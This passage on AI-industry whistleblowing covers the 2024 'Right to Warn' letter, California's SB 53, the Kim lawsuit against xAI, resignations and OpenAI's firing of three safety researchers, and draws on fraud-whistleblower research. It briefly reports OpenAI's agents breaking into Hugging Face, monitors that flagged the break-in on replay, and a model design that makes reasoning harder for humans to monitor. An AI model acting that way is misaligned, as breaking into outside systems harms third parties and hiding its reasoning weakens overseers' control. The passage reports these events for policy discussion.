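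The signatories argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their models than they must disclose, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. They said employees could disclose this information, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little protection because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories made four requests, all addressed to the companies.

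| Request | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no threats to vested equity | Partly met. OpenAI had already released most former staff, and Anthropic made a similar promise in 2024. SB 53 overrides only clauses that block protected disclosures. |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Partly met. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal process, and directors see the reports. It does not include an independent organisation. |
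| A culture in which staff may raise concerns openly, including in public, if they protect trade secrets | Disputed. Staff criticised OpenAI and Anthropic openly in September 2026, but OpenAI fired three of its critics on 1 October, for other reasons, it says. |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | Unmet in the United States, where no leading developer is known to have promised this. EU law protects some public disclosures. |

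OpenAI responded in 2024 that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff.

It is hard to say how much the letter changed the law, because California's SB 1047 already proposed whistleblower protections that spring. But the signatories' main legal complaint was that the law didn't cover dangers that broke no rule, and section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act both try to fix that. Advocates still cite the letter when they urge Congress to pass the federal bill.

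### Complaints inside the company

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two of its employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin attributes this account to the House Democrats' letter of 29 October, which cites The New York Times. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

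The two employees seem to have been right. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the events with its new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours before it happened. A replay is easier than a live test because the company already knows what happened. Even so, the result suggests that better monitoring could have given OpenAI time to stop the attack.

Neither employee is known to have told California's Attorney General, who might have demanded the monitoring records before the attack. An internal complaint left the decision to the executives who wanted the tests done quickly.

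Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued xAI and its current owner, SpaceX, under California law on 9 June 2026. He says he repeatedly warned that weak safeguards on the Grok chatbot "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law, in ways ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected safety measures and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to brief company leaders on AI safety. Neither company commented when he sued, and no ruling is known.

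Newsom signed SB 53 about two weeks after Kim's dismissal, so Kim has to rely on older law, under which a warning that a company *will* break the law is harder to use than a report that it already has. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* describes a more concrete allegation, that Ba misrepresented figures for a coding model to avoid audits required by EU rules. But section 1102.5 covers violations of state and federal law and does not mention foreign law. Under SB 53, a false account of safety tests might have been a violation in itself, and Kim's warnings about weapons might have qualified as a report of danger if his job covered those risks.

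### Testimony

In September 2024, a US Senate subcommittee heard from former insiders of OpenAI, Google and Meta. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, testified that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He is not known to have relied on any whistleblower law.

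His claim was unusually useful because it concerned past events that investigators could check. But a subcommittee cannot fine a developer, and no publicly known enforcement action followed. The clearest later development came the following year, when Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, co-sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill would protect workers who report security lapses of this kind, though its sponsors may have included such lapses for other reasons.

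In October 2026, the CBS News article *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* linked to a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" repeating an AI warning in testimony. The whistleblower was very probably Jacob Coxon, who had first given his warning on social media.

### Leaving and speaking out

Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He added that people building the technology sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

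Jacob Coxon's three years of observation covered Anthropic and another company, though the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) suggests that he spent them all watching Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his equity vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that the pressure to win would lead companies to cut corners later.

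That candour makes his warning more credible, but it also shows why whistleblower law could do little for him. He did not accuse Anthropic of a violation or identify a particular model as dangerous, and he addressed the public instead of an official.

Anthropic did not immediately comment. But Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work (research on making models do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development*, 2026).

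Four days after the resignation, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Coxon probably added to the pressure, but so did the summer's hacks. KJZZ reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had also signed an open letter in July calling for slower development.

David Robinson left OpenAI later that autumn after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, so he was well placed to know whether the company's published claims were accurate. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according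 to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

Robinson complained about OpenAI's culture, and is not reported to have accused the company of making a false statement. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him as wanting to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws". California has no general rule that developers must be careful, so an official who received the same complaint would have had little to enforce. Leaving freed him to say this in public, but it also meant he would not see the next launch from inside the company.

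The table compares the main cases.

| Who | Main claim | Channel | Legal protection relied on | Company's reply | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers, 2024 | Exit agreements hindered reports to regulators | Confidential report to the SEC | Securities law | Its policy protected such reports | No public penalty |
| Signatories of the June 2024 letter | Workers could not safely warn about risks | Open letter | None | Debate is crucial, and staff have a hotline | Requests partly met |
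| William Saunders, 2024 | Engineers could have stolen OpenAI's models | Senate testimony | None known | No specific reply known | A pending bill would protect such reports |
| Two OpenAI employees, before July 2026 | Poor monitoring of models in testing | Internal complaint | None known | Tests had to move fast | No known change before the hack |
| Devin Kim, 2025–26 | xAI rejected safety measures and fired him for objecting | Internal complaint, then a lawsuit | California law before SB 53 | No immediate comment | No known ruling |
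| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Developers are racing recklessly | Public resignation | None | No immediate comment, but a senior colleague agreed | Wide attention and a promised bill |
| David Robinson, 2026 | OpenAI's culture is not careful enough | Essay after leaving | None | It slows down when necessary | No known change |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, 2026 | OpenAI fired them on a pretext | Open letter after dismissal | None known | They mishandled sensitive information | Questions from Congress |

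### Has anyone used SB 53's protections?

By early December 2026, no public report, lawsuit or investigation was known to have relied on SB 53's whistleblower provisions. Officials could still have received as many as fifty reports with little public sign of them.

Confidentiality rules keep most reports to the Attorney General from the public, and his office generally will not confirm an investigation. If a tip leads him to the right documents, he can build a case on them without mentioning the tip. He can also sue under a different law, as he did against OpenAI. Internal reports are even harder for the public to see because they go to managers and directors.

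Retaliation claims would be easier to notice, since court complaints are usually public. But a worker may have agreed to private arbitration, or may settle before filing. Workers also have about three years to sue, so an employee fired in February 2026 could still bring the first case in early 2029.

Starting in 2027, the Attorney General's yearly summaries may show whether he has reviewed any reports from covered employees, but not whether those employees prevented an accident.

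### What AI workers think of the channels

There is little survey evidence on whether workers would use these channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative found that the frontier laboratory staff it surveyed had no confidence in the government, but that result cannot be applied to the whole workforce without a known sample size or random selection. No published survey appears to have tested whether a representative sample of these employees knows which officials SB 53 lets them report to.

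Workers in other industries often expect retaliation for reporting misconduct. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2020 survey of US employees, 79% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. Retaliation in such surveys can be as mild as being left out by colleagues, so the figure does not mean most of them lost their jobs.

On 11 September 2026, Tomek Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI fired him less than three weeks later. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but colleagues who saw his post also saw that he was fired.

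Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. He runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so his view is not surprising, but the way OpenAI handled the dismissals gives his argument some support. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. He says the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Employees who cannot find out what they are allowed to tell outside investigators will probably tell them less than the rules permit.

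### Evidence from fraud cases

Researchers know much more about whistleblowers who expose financial fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), traced who had revealed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had left under pressure or had been given different duties.

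The same researchers found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but the industry also differs from others in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) made a better comparison, looking at lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the federal law on fraud against the government, before and after appeals court rulings that made rewards more attractive. Whistleblowers responded by filing more lawsuits, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

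Rewards may also deter fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that the Dodd-Frank Act's reward programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at the companies most exposed to it, compared with similar companies that already faced state reward laws. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) found that penalties on companies were about $93 million higher in fraud cases involving a whistleblower, though this may be because whistleblowers are more common in large frauds.

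Legal protection without rewards has a less encouraging record. Richard Moberly (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower provisions. Workers won 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% of appeals. Many lost on legal technicalities, such as a missed deadline or an employer the act did not cover, before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated.

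Protection can still encourage reporting if it reduces the financial loss from dismissal. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more complaints about workplace safety after US states increased unemployment benefits. A researcher who could count on a year's income would presumably also find it easier to report a failed test.

Internal reporting systems also seem to help. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports at about a thousand listed US companies. They wrote in Harvard Business Review in 2018 that companies whose use of these systems was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so the reports did not necessarily cause the difference.

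### Which results carry over to AI?

A fraud has usually already happened by the time someone reports it, and investigators can compare the company's accounts with its bank records. A dangerous AI model may not have harmed anyone yet, and two competent researchers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether releasing it would lead to a catastrophe.

A false safety statement is much more like fraud than a danger alone is, because an official can check the statement against a test log without forecasting anything. The fraud research should therefore apply fairly well to reports of false statements, violated safety frameworks and concealed incidents, and much less well to reports of danger alone.

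Moberly's findings also apply to California, because a worker suing under SB 53 could lose before a court considered what the company did to her. She may not be a covered employee, the danger she reported may be too small to qualify, or she may have told the wrong person.

The SEC's cash rewards for whistleblowers would be difficult to copy in AI regulation. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects, but only when the sanctions exceed $1 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so a whistleblower would receive nothing under the SEC's rule. Without that threshold, she could receive between $100,000 and $300,000, which is about three to ten weeks' pay for an engineer who earns $1.6 million a year in salary and equity. A reward based on the EU's larger fines could be worth much more, but the EU has no such programme for AI.

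A successful warning about danger may produce no penalty. If a researcher persuades her company to repair a model before release, there is no penalty money to share with her. A legislature could pay a fixed sum for information that leads to a verified repair, but nobody has tested this with AI companies.

Rewards linked to penalties might tempt a worker to wait while a violation grows. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but if a model is due for release next week, even a delay too short to count as unreasonable could mean that the report comes after the release.

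### Would protection encourage mistaken reports?

AI researchers disagree about the risks, so some sincere reports will be wrong. Mikita Balesni, another of the three researchers OpenAI fired, had posted in September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. An investigator at the Attorney General's office could not confirm or refute that. But SB 53 would not protect a report that made only this claim, since it describes no specific danger or violation.

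Large reward programmes attract poor tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. But officials can discard repetitive submissions quickly, and only a few companies employ people who could report on frontier models.

If California received 100 reports a year, spent $20,000 checking each one, and found five serious problems, the checks would cost $2 million, or $400,000 for each problem found. Even if only one in a thousand of those problems would have led to the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, the expected damage would be $1 million per problem, more than twice the cost of finding it.

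A mistaken report can also take up the developer's time and disrupt a launch, but protecting a report does not require anyone to believe it or delay a release. A mistake does far less damage in a confidential call to an official than in a post that reaches 100 million people, so the risk of error is a good reason to build private channels that workers trust.

### Would it expose dangerous secrets?

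The objection about secrecy is stronger. A report may contain instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, or enough about the model's design to help a rival or a foreign government. Developers have reason to worry about spies. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that a man suspected of bugging meetings at OpenAI was arrested a few weeks before the firings.

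The firings show that it can be hard to separate a trade secret from a safety warning. OpenAI's investigation reportedly began after a September article about its Astra model, whose design was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to humans. The design is commercially valuable, but people outside the company have a strong interest in knowing that a powerful model has become harder to monitor.

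OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing design details to an outside expert. Engadget reports that they deny being the article's source. They also say in their open letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. If that is true, he did roughly what a careful whistleblower should do, even though SB 53 does not protect reports to outside experts.

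Supporters usually reply that whistleblower laws reduce leaks by giving workers a safer alternative. A researcher can tell the Attorney General that a safeguard fails without explaining how to defeat it. Those who signed the 2024 letter agreed that workers should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first.

This reply is convincing only if the official can understand the warning. A worker who doubts that the official can will want a second opinion from an expert, and asking for one can get her fired. In April 2024, OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

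Approved experts bound by confidentiality could give workers that second opinion without exposing secrets. OpenAI is already arranging to bring outside safety assessors into the company, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. California could add such assessors to the list of people to whom a covered employee may report a danger.
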